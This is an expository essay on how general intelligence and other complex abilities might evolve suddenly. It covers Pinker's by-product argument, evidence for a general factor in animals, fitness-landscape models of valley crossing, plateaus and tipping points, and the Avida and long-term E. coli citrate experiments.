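People don't seem to just learn these phrases by heart, because small children produce versions they can't have heard from adults, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", where "behind" means "after". Pinker also cites experiments in which simple spatial reasoning interfered with people's thinking about time and possession.

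If mathematics is a by-product, people should find it hard, and they do. Children learn to talk without lessons but need years of schooling to do long division. Adults without training in physics tend to think about motion much as medieval scholars did, as if a thrown stone carried a push that gradually runs out. Wallace saw an enormous gap between the trained mathematician and the forager, but he would have seen nearly as large a gap between the mathematician and an unschooled Englishman.

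Pinker says he sees no need to give exaptation a primary role in explaining the human mind, even though his account of science is a clear case of it. His point seems to be that selection built the main parts of the mind, including the habit of applying old reasoning to new subjects, which would have helped a hunter who met an unfamiliar animal. If he is right, selection favoured some generality directly, and only its extension to subjects like algebra is a by-product.

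### An old capacity can appear suddenly

An ability that arises in this way can seem to appear much more suddenly than it evolved. Imagine a lineage in which hunting rewards the ability to keep the steps of a plan in order. Over 100,000 generations, the average individual goes from managing three steps to managing six, a rise of about 0.0007 per cent per generation. Suppose long division requires managing four steps. The average passes four after about 41,500 generations, but nobody does long division because written numbers haven't been invented. Someone invents them in generation 100,000, and within a lifetime people are doing long division. A test of arithmetic would show ability rising from nothing to competence in one generation, even though planning had improved gradually over the whole period and the capacity for long division had existed for more than a million years.

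Chimpanzees provide a real example. Some populations in the far west of Africa crack nuts with stones, while chimpanzees elsewhere do not, even where both are available. In a commentary published with Burkart and colleagues' paper, the primatologist Andrew Whiten describes experiments in which chimpanzees that had never cracked a nut, some of them from East Africa, learned to do it after watching one that could. They evidently had the capacity already and lacked only an example to copy. Similarly, captive apes and monkeys use tools far more readily than wild members of the same species.

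The earliest evidence of a skill therefore gives only a minimum age for the capacity behind it. In archaeology, an absence of early carvings or notations could mean either that people were unable to make them or that they had no reason to. (Some AI forecasts also rely on the idea that training for one purpose can produce general abilities as a by-product.) But anyone can claim that a capacity lay hidden for as long as a theory requires, so the claim needs independent support. For nut-cracking, that support comes from teaching the animals, but we can't test whether *Homo erectus* could have learned to read.

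### Does selection reward generality?

Many biologists and psychologists think that the typical animal mind is largely a bundle of specialised skills, or modules, each of which handles one kind of problem quickly and without much learning. For example, a digging wasp seems intelligent when it checks the size of its burrow before putting in a larva and some prey, but if something interrupts it, it starts the whole sequence again.

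Selection can easily favour a module, because a module does one useful thing and needs little brain tissue. It is harder to explain why selection would favour general learning, which seems to need a lot of tissue and helps only if the animal learns something useful in time. A general learner also has to work out which of the many things around it deserve attention, often while under threat from predators.

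Selection might still favour a general ability when an animal faces many problems, especially if some of them change quickly. Suppose that solving a problem adds 2 units of fitness and that an inborn skill for one problem subtracts 1. A general ability subtracts 5 and solves 80 per cent of all problems. With three problems, an animal gains a net 3 units from inborn skills but loses 0.2 from general ability. With ten problems, it gains 10 from inborn skills and 11 from general ability. If half of those ten problems change too quickly for inborn skills to evolve, the gain from inborn skills falls to at most 5, while the gain from general ability remains 11.

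The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what selection favours. The general learner never gained anything from problems that its ancestors had not met. Selection favoured it for handling a wide range of the problems that did arise, and its ability to solve others was a by-product. If new problems keep arising, however, coping with the unfamiliar is itself a recurrent task, and selection can favour it like any other.

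### The evidence for a general factor in animals

Burkart and colleagues argue that general intelligence is not unique to humans. Their best evidence comes from mice, which show a general factor resembling the human *g*. Mice that score high on it are also better at selective attention and search a complicated maze more efficiently. Training their working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) raised the general factor. Boldness does not seem to explain the pattern, because drugs that reduce anxiety made mice explore more but did not improve their scores.

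Results from apes are less consistent. One team tested 106 chimpanzees on physical and social tasks and found two factors. Another gave most of the same tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor. About half of the variation in that factor was heritable, and the results held up when 86 of the animals were retested two years later. The disagreement may be largely statistical, since the first team sorted the tasks into categories before the analysis and the second did not. Across 62 primate species, a single factor accounts for 65 per cent of the variation in measures such as reported innovation, tool use and social learning, and species with larger brains score higher on it. But when researchers pooled the individual scores of 99 animals from seven species, they found no general factor.

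Even strong evidence for a general factor would not show that animals have a general ability. The psychologist Franck Ramus, another commentator, argues that a mind made entirely of modules would produce one too, because its modules are all made of the same materials. For example, a mutation that slightly damages every neuron makes the animal worse at everything. If eight tests each measure a completely separate module, and these shared influences make every pair of scores correlate at 0.3, the first factor accounts for (1 + 7 × 0.3)/8 of the variation, or 39 per cent. Studies of mice typically report 30 to 40 per cent.

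Shuker and colleagues raise a different problem with the comparisons between species. These comparisons count how often observers have reported each behaviour in the wild. An observer watching a large group sees more animals, and so more of every kind of behaviour, which makes the counts rise together whether or not the species is clever.

 

Testing whether an animal can use an ability for a purpose other than the one it evolved for is a better measure of generality than any of these correlations. In their response to the commentaries, Burkart and colleagues call for more experiments of this kind and report that abilities sometimes carry over fully, sometimes partly and sometimes not at all. Practice complicates such tests because it can make a skill fast and automatic. Chess players recognise familiar positions at a glance, though nobody has an inborn module for chess. An animal's mind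 can therefore look like a bundle of specialised skills even if general learning produced many of them.

### Variable environments and social learning

If generality helps when problems keep changing, animals in unpredictable places should have more of it. Biologists call this the cognitive buffer hypothesis, and comparisons between species give it some support. Bird and primate species that innovate more tend to have larger brains. Larger-brained species of birds, mammals, and amphibians and reptiles are also more likely to establish themselves in new regions.

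The kind of variation probably matters. Mental flexibility did not help the chickadees of the Sierra Nevada live longer. This may be because the mountain winters, though harsh, come every year, and a specialised skill can solve a problem that recurs predictably.

Burkart and colleagues accept that flexibility is useful in new surroundings, but they think social learning determined which species could sustain the large brain it requires. A young animal that learns alone may never discover useful skills, however large its brain. One that follows its mother picks up techniques that have already kept an adult alive, so it benefits more reliably from extra brain tissue. Octopuses don't fit this idea well, since they are flexible problem-solvers but live short and mostly solitary lives.

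Another difficulty, according to Whiten, is that social learning could also weaken selection for ingenuity, because it saves animals from having to work things out themselves. Most chimpanzees that crack nuts probably could not have invented the technique, but they can learn it by watching their elders. Human children copy even the steps in a demonstration that plainly do nothing, which other apes apparently don't do.

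## How small steps can produce sudden change: models of fitness landscapes

In the square-root model of brain size, a 1 per cent rise in the payoff to thinking raised the best brain size by about 2 per cent, and the population evolved towards it. A steady rise in the payoff produced a steady rise in brain size because there was only one fitness peak, with no valley of lower fitness to cross. Under some other assumptions about how genes affect fitness, a population stays put for 100,000 generations and then changes within a thousand, although selection works by the same rule throughout.

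In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the usual way of picturing this, the fitness landscape. Each point stands for a combination of genes, neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and the height of a point is the fitness of an animal with that combination. A population is a cluster of nearby points. Selection moves it uphill, and drift moves it at random. Since selection depends only on the slope where the population is, it can leave the population on top of a low hill with a higher one nearby. Wright wanted to know how a species gets from one hill to the next.

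Biologists also draw fitness landscapes over traits such as brain size, as Lande (1976) did in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*. A trait landscape can look quite different from a genotype landscape for the same animal. If thousands of mutations each add a little to brain size, some combinations may be harmful, but the population has plenty of other mutations to use, so the slope for brain size is smooth.

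### A smooth slope

By the breeder's equation, a population on a landscape with a single peak evolves quickly where the slope is steep and slows down near the top, provided many genes affect the trait. If it closes 1 per cent of the gap between its average brain size and the best size in each generation, it gets halfway in 69 generations and almost all the way in 500. If the peak keeps moving at a steady rate, the population ends up following at the same rate, a fixed distance behind. When the best size rises by 0.01 cubic centimetres per generation, for example, the average trails it by one cubic centimetre.

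On this kind of landscape, brain size changes as the environment changes. A sudden jump in brain size would need a sudden change in diet, climate or competitors.

At a fine enough scale, though, a population climbs even this slope in steps, although it has no valley to cross. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, one particular mutation would raise fitness by 1 per cent and arises once in 100 million births. It appears about every 10,000 generations, and about 99 times in 100 it then disappears by chance. It therefore takes about a million generations for the mutation to establish itself, but fewer than 2,000 more for it to spread through the population. Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues (2020), in *Punctuated equilibrium as the default mode of evolution of large populations*, proved that this pattern is general when useful mutations are rare. The population spends nearly all its time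 near what mathematicians call saddle points, where one type has taken over and is stable against every worse mutant but not against the next better one. The time a takeover needs grows only with the logarithm of population size.

The result depends on useful mutations being so rare that one finishes spreading before the next begins. If 10,000 different mutations would each help by 1 per cent, a successful one appears every 100 generations, so more than a dozen are spreading at any time and the average rises smoothly. Brain size is probably closer to this case of many useful mutations, since guppies responded immediately to selection on it. A skill that depends on a few particular genes could be closer to the case where useful mutations are rare.

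### A valley between two hills

Some mutations help only in combination. In a hypothetical example, a longer childhood might increase fitness only if the child also copies its elders closely, and reduce it otherwise. A population with neither mutation then faces a fitness valley.

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long a population takes to get across. In the simplest case there are N individuals that reproduce without sex. The first mutation occurs with probability μ₀ per birth and lowers fitness by δ. The second occurs with probability μ₁ in carriers of the first, and an individual with both has an advantage of s over the original type. The number of successful crossings per generation is approximately

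Nμ₀√(μ₁s) when δ is much smaller than 2√(μ₁s)

Nμ₀μ₁s/δ when δ is much larger than 2√(μ₁s)

The square root arises because a few neutral mutants found families that last a long time by chance. Most leave no descendants after a few generations, but about one in T has descendants that last for T generations. By then there are about T of them, so the family has included roughly T² individuals. In each, the second mutation has a probability μ₁s of occurring and surviving. Success therefore becomes likely once T² reaches 1/(μ₁s), when the family has lasted 1/√(μ₁s) generations, and the first mutant has a probability of about √(μ₁s) of founding a family that lasts that long. If the first mutation is harmful, selection nearly always ends the family within about 1/δ generations. The chance of lasting that long is about δ, and a family that does includes about 1/δ² individuals, so the probability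 of success is about δ × μ₁s/δ² = μ₁s/δ, which is the second formula.

Both formulas apply when first mutants are rare (Nμ₀ well below 1), s is small but much greater than 1/N, and the second mutation arrives while carriers of the first are still a small minority. The last condition requires N to be much greater than 1/√(μ₁s) if the first mutation is neutral. If the first mutation is harmful, the threshold is lower, about (1/δ) ln(δ²/μ₁s). In a smaller population, the first mutation usually has to spread through the whole population by drift before the second arrives. The rate is then about μ₀ if the first mutation is neutral.

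The table gives the expected number of crossings in an ape population with N = 10,000 over seven million years, or 280,000 generations of 25 years each. Here, the two mutations together raise fitness by 1 per cent, the first alone lowers it by 0.1 per cent, and the mutation rate is the same for both steps.

| Mutation rate for each step | First mutation costs 0.1% | First mutation neutral |
|---|---|---|
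| 1 in 100 million | 0.000003 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.6 | 9 |

At the lower mutation rate, the expected wait to cross the valley is 100 billion generations if the first mutation reduces fitness. The population is too small for the neutral formula, so the neutral entry uses μ₀ instead. At the higher rate, the fitness reduction falls between the ranges where the two formulas apply, and the full equation gives a crossing about every 109,000 generations. The thousandfold rise in the mutation rate makes crossing nearly a million times as frequent because both mutations occur more often.

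The chance that a given letter of human DNA mutates between parent and child is roughly one in 100 million. To raise the chance of each step to one in 100,000, any one of about a thousand different mutations would have to be enough to produce it. That doesn't seem absurd for a change such as a longer childhood, which many genes affect, but it would be for a change to one particular spot in one protein. So whether a fitness valley is a barrier depends a great deal on how many different mutations could produce each step, and nobody knows that number for any step in the evolution of human cognition.

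In the case where the first mutation is harmful, at the higher rate, the trajectory stays flat and then rises abruptly. Once the pair is established, it spreads in about 920 generations, less than a hundredth of the average wait. The timing of the rise is mostly luck. About 9 per cent of identical populations would cross within the first 10,000 generations, and 8 per cent would still not have crossed after 280,000. In principle, two ape lineages could have had the same opportunities and differed only in this luck. But such an explanation would fit almost any history, so it needs independent evidence.

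### How population size, sex and subdivision affect the crossing

Populations usually have other ways to improve while they wait to cross a valley. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) models a population that can either cross a valley or take a single mutation that helps at once but leads to a lower peak, but not both. If the single mutation raises fitness by 1 per cent and the pair across the valley raises it by 2 per cent, with the same loss of fitness in the valley and the higher mutation rate as before, the paper's formulas put the chance of crossing the valley at about 24 per cent in a population of 100, a few per cent at most in a population of 10,000, and roughly 50 per cent in a population of a million.

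Small populations can cross a fitness valley because drift can spread the harmful first mutation to everyone and because selection for the immediately beneficial alternative is weak. In very large populations, some individuals always carry the first mutation, and the alternative takes so long to spread that the second mutation has time to occur. Ochs and Desai call populations of intermediate size "greedy" because they nearly always evolve the immediately beneficial alternative. Geneticists usually put the long-term breeding population of human ancestors at around 10,000, which is in the greedy range for these numbers.

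But apes reproduce sexually, and sex can both create and destroy the useful pair. Two parents who each carry one of the mutations can have a child with both, but a parent who carries single copies of both, on different chromosomes, passes them on together to only a quarter of its children. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that crossing is fastest when the genes are close enough together that recombination separates them at a rate of about s/2, or once in 200 births when s is 1 per cent. When the genes are far apart and the first mutations are harmful, the natural logarithm of the waiting time is about Nδ²/s. In the example above this is 1, so sex makes little difference. In a population of 100,000 it is 10, a factor of about 22,000 in the waiting time. In a population of a million it is 100, and the crossing will effectively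 never happen. Sex therefore removes the advantage of very large populations in Ochs and Desai's model, at least for genes that are far apart.

Valleys that need more than two mutations aren't always much harder to cross. If all the intermediates are neutral and the population is large enough, needing a third mutation makes a crossing only about six times less likely at the higher mutation rate. But if each intermediate has a 0.1 per cent fitness disadvantage, needing a third mutation makes a crossing about a hundred times less likely, and the expected number of crossings in the table falls from 2.6 to about 0.03.

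Nelson and Grishin (2019), in *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, simulated whole genes for tiny proteins instead of two fixed mutations. They estimated that genes of this kind in human mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, have about a one in ten chance of crossing a valley roughly half a per cent deep in six million years. This gives limited support to the idea that valleys mattered in human evolution, because the mutation rate they used for mitochondrial DNA is about 2,000 times the rate for the rest of the genome. Also, in the deepest crossings, a second mutation at the same site largely reversed the first, leaving the gene roughly where it had started.

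Wright proposed that a species could cross a valley if it was divided into many small groups. Drift takes one group across, and selection takes it up the higher hill. Its members then do so well that they send out more migrants, whose genes move the other groups to the higher hill too. Coyne and colleagues (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, point out that this requires a subdivided species, genes that interact in particular ways, drift that overcomes selection, and migration that depends on the genetic make-up of each group. Ordinary uphill selection needs only a population larger than 1/s, where s is the selective advantage (100 individuals for an advantage of 1 per cent). According to *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, subdivision can speed up valley crossing, but only if the migration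 rate falls within certain limits. Early hominins probably lived in small, scattered groups, but we can't tell whether they met the other conditions.

### A plateau with hidden movement

If the first mutation is neutral, the valley becomes a plateau. Real plateaus can be enormous because so many genotypes can produce the same animal.

A population keeps moving across a plateau even though the animals' traits stay the same. In each generation, Nμ new neutral mutations appear, where μ is now the total rate of neutral mutation per individual, and each has a 1/N chance of eventually spreading to everyone. Neutral changes therefore accumulate at the rate μ, whatever the population size. In a stretch of DNA with 10,000 letters where mutations have no effect, the population would accumulate about 28 changes in 280,000 generations. Each change slightly alters which further mutations are within reach.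 Eventually the population may be one mutation away from higher fitness, and fitness jumps when that mutation spreads.

In *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (2000) compared drifting across a plateau of equal fitness with crossing a valley of lower fitness. A large plateau can hold a population back because only a few places on it lead to higher fitness. Even so, they found that populations escape along these neutral paths orders of magnitude faster than they cross valleys. The time it takes to cross a valley depends more on its width than on its depth.

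The best-known demonstration uses RNA, a chain built from four kinds of chemical letters that folds up as some of the letters pair with others. Many different sequences fold into the same shape. In *Continuity in Evolution* (1998), Walter Fontana and Peter Schuster simulated a population of RNA molecules in which those closest in shape to a target copied themselves fastest. Similarity to the target rose in jumps, separated by long periods when it hardly changed even though the sequences kept changing. These periods took up most of the time, although there were plenty of mutations and no fitness valleys to cross.

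Species can also accumulate mutations that have no effect until something in the environment or the genome reveals them. *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation* (2013) uses a simple model to argue that populations can cross even wide valleys this way. The argument relies on the number of possible combinations. Any particular set of three mutations is unlikely to be useful, but 100 hidden mutations contain 161,700 such sets.

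The steady total rate of genetic change on the human branch is therefore compatible with a long plateau and a late jump. The jump itself may involve only one or two mutations out of millions. (In a long-running laboratory experiment, bacteria gained the ability to feed on citrate after some 30,000 generations, and earlier mutations that did nothing so obvious had made it possible.)

Whether a path acts as a slope, a plateau or a valley also depends on the mutation rate. In the example with the higher rate, a first mutation that changes fitness by much less than 0.03 per cent in either direction is effectively neutral, because the second mutation usually arrives before selection has time to act on the first.

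### An S-shaped benefit and a tipping point

A population can also change suddenly without any rare mutation, but only if the benefits of a trait accelerate before they level off.

In the earlier model, a brain of size b adds 2√b to an ape's fitness and subtracts cb, so the best brain size is 1/c², which is 1 when c = 1. A skill such as planned hunting in a team might add nothing to fitness below a brain size of 2. Its benefit could then rise in a straight line to 2 units at a size of 6 and stay level after that, so that its graph looks like an S with straight edges. With this skill included, the fitness landscape has two peaks for some values of c.

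| Cost per unit of brain (c) | Lower peak: brain size | Fitness there | Upper peak: brain size | Fitness there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.11 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 6.0 | 2.10 |
| 0.7 | none | – | 6.0 | 2.70 |

Suppose the population starts with a brain size of 1, and a slowly improving diet lowers the fitness penalty for brain tissue by 1 per cent every thousand generations. The brain grows gradually from 1 to 2 over about 35,000 generations. For most of that time the upper peak offers much higher fitness, but the population can't reach it because a slightly larger brain would reduce fitness. When the penalty falls to 0.71, the dip between the peaks disappears, and every increase in brain size up to 6 raises fitness. If the average brain then grew by just 0.1 per cent per generation, a fourteenth of the rate in the guppy experiment,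 it would triple in 1,100 generations, or about 27,000 years, while the penalty fell by only about another 1 per cent.

A temporary period of good food could have permanent effects, because the brain does not immediately shrink back when the diet worsens again. If the cost rises back to 0.9, brain size stays at 6, whereas it was 1.2 at the same cost while the cost was falling. The brain starts to shrink when the cost exceeds 0.91, and the population returns to the lower peak only when the cost exceeds 1.21.

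The numbers are invented, and a real population would tip somewhat earlier because some individuals already have larger brains than average. Some real abilities might have an S-shaped benefit. Know-how, language and cooperation, the three traits Pinker emphasizes, each raise the value of the others, so having a little of all three might bring much less than half the benefit of having a lot. If returns diminished from the beginning, however, the three would still have grown gradually, as Pinker expects. Culture might also have an S-shaped benefit, because knowledge can build up only if people copy it accurately enough.

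Tipping and valley crossing imply different patterns among related lineages. A tipping point depends on the environment, so similar apes in similar places should reach it at about the same time. Valley crossings should happen at random, and usually in only one lineage. Small-brained hominins such as *Homo naledi* lived long after other members of the genus had evolved large brains. This might favour valley crossing, though the small-brained hominins may have eaten different food and so faced different conditions.

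### Peak shifts and punctuated equilibrium

Drift can also move a trait that many genes affect, such as brain size, from one peak to another. Drift has to push the population's average for the trait down into the valley while selection keeps pulling it back. *Neo-Darwinian evolution implies punctuated equilibria* (Newman, Cohen and Kipnis, 1985) and *Expected time for random genetic drift of a population* (Lande, 1985) both show that the expected wait for such a shift grows exponentially with population size. If the valley is 0.1 per cent less fit than the peak, the wait includes a factor of roughly e^(0.002N), where N is the population size. That factor is about 7 for a population of 1,000 and nearly 500 million for a population of 10,000.

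The shift is very short by comparison, and usually too short to show up in the fossil record. If a population moves down from its old peak slowly, selection pulls it back, so the populations that get across are nearly always those that happened to descend quickly. Selection then moves them up the other side.

This resembles punctuated equilibrium, which Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972. They argued that species typically change little for millions of years, and that new species form quickly in small populations cut off at the edge of the ancestor's range. Fossils from the main range would therefore show the old species and then, suddenly, the new one. In their theory, new species arise through ordinary mutations that follow one another unusually quickly. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that Eldredge and Gould did not propose that a single giant mutation produces a new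 species.

Peak-shift models produce long periods of little change and short bursts, as does Eldredge and Gould's theory of punctuated equilibrium. In their theory, the bursts happen when a species splits in two, but in peak-shift models a single population of hominins could move from one peak to another without splitting. So if the human lineage did have a burst of brain growth, that alone would not confirm Eldredge and Gould's theory.

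Some people took punctuated equilibrium as a challenge to the standard theory of evolution. Charlesworth, Lande and Slatkin (1982) replied that population genetics could account for the evidence, and they seem to have been right. Why Evolution Is True's *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021) likewise points out that standard theory allows the pace of evolution to vary widely. The biologist Ernst Mayr, quoted in *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)*, stressed that how gradual a change is doesn't depend on how fast it is. The ape with the S-shaped benefit illustrates this. No child's brain differs much from its parents', yet the tripling takes about 0.4 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees.

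Missing layers of rock can make a slow change in the fossil record look like such a burst. Lande had helped to show that the punctuated pattern is possible in theory, but he didn't think that most species followed it. In a follow-up paper, *The dynamics of peak shifts and the pattern of morphological evolution*, he concluded that stasis is not the rule in detailed, measured sequences of fossils. These sequences show periods of relative stability alternating with fluctuating trends and rapid changes.

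### More dimensions and missing measurements

A fitness landscape drawn on paper has only two horizontal dimensions, but a genome has billions of letters that can mutate, so a population that faces a valley in one direction may have a ridge in another. Suppose ten mutations together produce the best possible genotype, having none of them is the worst, and the fitness of every combination in between is random. The mutations can occur in 3,628,800 orders. On average, fitness rises at every step in one out of 362,880 orders, which leaves ten uphill routes. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) shows that high peaks become widely reachable if a population can cross even one valley on the way.

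Valleys still matter, because real landscapes aren't random and real populations don't start at the worst point. After millions of years of selection, an ape is already near a peak, where most mutations do harm and few ways up remain. A population may also never find a route that exists, as the RNA molecules show.

The landscape also changes as the population evolves. An ape benefits less from being able to outwit its rivals once they are clever too, and more from being able to learn from others once they know something. *Game changing mutation* models a mutation that can change how the other genes affect fitness. A population may then cross a valley with that mutation alone, whereas the usual theory requires at least two mutations.

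Weissman and colleagues wrote in 2009 that very little was known about which fitness landscapes are typical in nature. For cognition, there is hardly any evidence. The experiments on guppies and flies measured how fitness changes with brain size or learning ability at one point on the landscape. Nobody has measured how combinations of mutations affected the fitness of early hominins, and nobody can do so directly because these species are extinct.

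Crossing a valley, reaching the end of a plateau and passing a tipping point can all produce the same sudden rise in the fossil record, so we could not tell from fossils alone which had occurred. DNA might help distinguish them. If hominins crossed a valley or left a plateau, a few mutations should account for much of the change. If they passed a tipping point, we would expect small shifts in many genes at about the time of some change in food or climate.

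## Experiments that watched complex abilities evolve

Nobody can rerun human evolution with a different diet or different mutations. But bacteria go through thousands of generations in a few years, and researchers can freeze some of them along the way and revive them later. Computer programs that copy themselves with errors also evolve, and the computer can record every ancestor. In both cases, researchers have watched a new ability appear and then traced the mutations behind it. None of these populations evolved anything like general intelligence, but they let us test ideas about valleys, plateaus and useful intermediate steps that we can only guess at for early hominins.

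### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is software that holds a population of small self-copying programs. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 identical programs. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. About one in 400 instructions was miscopied, and occasionally the copy gained or lost an instruction, so the ancestor produced roughly one mutation for every four or five offspring. Each new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent, so programs that copied themselves faster became more common without anyone selecting them.

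A program could copy itself faster by solving logic problems. It could read in strings of 32 ones and zeros, and it received extra processing time if it output the right answer to any of nine problems. The two easiest each doubled its speed. The hardest, called EQU, multiplied its speed by 32 and required the program to compare two strings, writing a 1 wherever they matched and a 0 wherever they differed. The instruction set included only one logic operation, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU took at least five NANDs, plus other instructions to move the intermediate results around in the right order. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

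They then ran the same world with different rewards.

| Problems that earned processing time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

This is probably the cleanest test there is of the claim that selection builds complex abilities through intermediates that are useful in themselves. The ancestor, the mutation rate and the reward for EQU were the same in every run, and only the rewards for simpler problems changed. The populations rewarded only for EQU did not fail for lack of trying, either. They tested 21.5 million genotypes on average, against 12.2 million when all nine problems paid, because they tended to have shorter genomes and faster generations. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so an unguided search has almost no chance. (No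 successes in 50 attempts doesn't mean that success is impossible. The true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.)

No single intermediate was essential. EQU evolved at least once no matter which one or two of the simpler problems went unrewarded, and it took between 51 and 721 mutational steps in the populations where it evolved.

### One path in detail

Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent that led to EQU in one population. It took 111 steps, counting only births where the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful ones reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent and may have spread along with a useful mutation that arose soon afterwards.

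One of the harmful mutations came just before EQU appeared. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND as a rewarded function, which cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genotype. The next mutation on the line produced EQU and destroyed another simple function. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Together the two mutations lost rewards worth a factor of 8 and gained one worth a factor of 32, so they quadrupled the program's rewards. The line had crossed a fitness valley, as in the models. In three of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful one step earlier.

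In every population, programs went from not performing EQU at all to performing it perfectly in a single step, which took one mutation in 19 populations and two simultaneous mutations in the other four. But in the population with the 111 steps, EQU used 35 instructions, and 22 of those were also needed for simpler functions. All but one of the new instructions it relied on were in place before any program performed EQU, so testing only for EQU would have missed nearly all of the evolution that led to it.

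Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the simpler functions. They reply that the theory requires useful intermediates. This defends the theory well, but it leaves open whether life as an ape offers similarly useful intermediates. The researchers chose the rewards and made them double with each additional NAND that a function needs. A mutation that doubled an animal's number of offspring would be extraordinary, but these programs could get several mutations with that large a benefit in a row.

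### Bacteria that began to eat citrate

The other famous experiment, which had no designed series of rewards, began in 1988, when Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. They are still evolving, and *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* reports that they have reached 75,000 generations. Each day the laboratory moves 1 per cent of every population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria divide six or seven times. The laboratory freezes a sample every 500 generations.

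The bacteria live on a little glucose. The liquid also contains about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, included because citrate binds iron. Citrate would be a large second source of food, but *E. coli* can't take it up when oxygen is present. Microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species.

In January 2003, one of the twelve flasks looked much cloudier than the rest. Blount (2011) recounts in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that cloudiness had always meant contamination before, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Three weeks later, the restarted population also turned cloudy, because some of its bacteria were living on citrate.

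The ability to use citrate may have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any flask at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only because of earlier ones in that population. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by reviving bacteria from different generations and letting them evolve again. If one rare mutation were enough, bacteria from every generation should succeed equally often. But 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain produced no citrate-eaters, and neither did 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. In replays from 270 bacteria of various generations, citrate use evolved again 17 times, always from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later.

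### Potentiation, actualisation and refinement

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) sequenced 29 bacteria from this population and divided its history into three stages.

During potentiation, the population accumulated mutations that made citrate use possible but did not produce it. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three coexisting branches. In the branch that later produced the citrate-eaters, 8 of the 37 bacteria used in the replays evolved the ability again, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two branches combined. Blount and colleagues infer at least two potentiating mutations, one before the split and one after.

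Actualisation is the step at which the ability first appears. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene normally stays off when oxygen is present. By generation 31,500, a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters had been duplicated, which put a second copy of *citT* next to a switch that works in oxygen. When researchers engineered this one change into potentiated bacteria, they did not start growing on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, long after the daily transfer would have taken place, and even then they grew erratically. The engineered bacteria still had a 1 per cent advantage over the same strain without the change.

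Refinement made the ability useful as the bacteria gained more copies of the new arrangement over the next 1,500 generations or so, up to nine in one case. Artificially adding many copies to a potentiated bacterium was enough to make it grow well on citrate, but adding them to the ancestor or to bacteria from the other two branches produced only slow and unreliable growth. This is strong evidence that the earlier mutations changed the effect of the later one.

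The number of bacteria in the flask rose several-fold within about a week, after some 33,000 generations without such a rise. Mutations had meanwhile accumulated at a nearly steady rate, so counting them would not have predicted the rise. The rate increased only after the citrate-eating bacteria lost a DNA repair gene.

### The objection from faster experiments

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argue that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's procedure. They either gave bacteria only citrate to eat, or added a little glucose or glycerol and transferred them weekly instead of daily. They obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, the first within 12 generations and well-refined ones within 100. The mutations were similar to those in Lenski's flask, with extra copies of *citT* and a new switch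 for it.

Most of these mutants came from a different strain of *E. coli*, K-12. When the cell takes in citrate, it releases a smaller molecule, succinate, which K-12 can take back in. Lenski's strain needs a further mutation to do this. It still produced citrate-eaters in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks, though none reached the refined stage.

Minnich and Hovde (2025) go further in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. They estimate that about one cell in 10¹⁴ would both turn on *citT* and fix the succinate problem, and roughly that many cells had lived in the experiment by then. On this view, citrate use took so long to evolve because it needed two rare mutations, and the population's earlier history had little to do with it. They think all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if Lenski had chosen the K-12 strain.

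Their figure fits the failure of the ancestral strain, since 8.4 trillion cells would yield only about 0.08 double mutants. But it doesn't explain why later bacteria did better in the replays. Those bacteria also didn't seem to need both mutations. Blount and colleagues compared four of the new citrate-eaters with their sequenced parents and found changes affecting *citT*, but no other mutation that seemed related to citrate.

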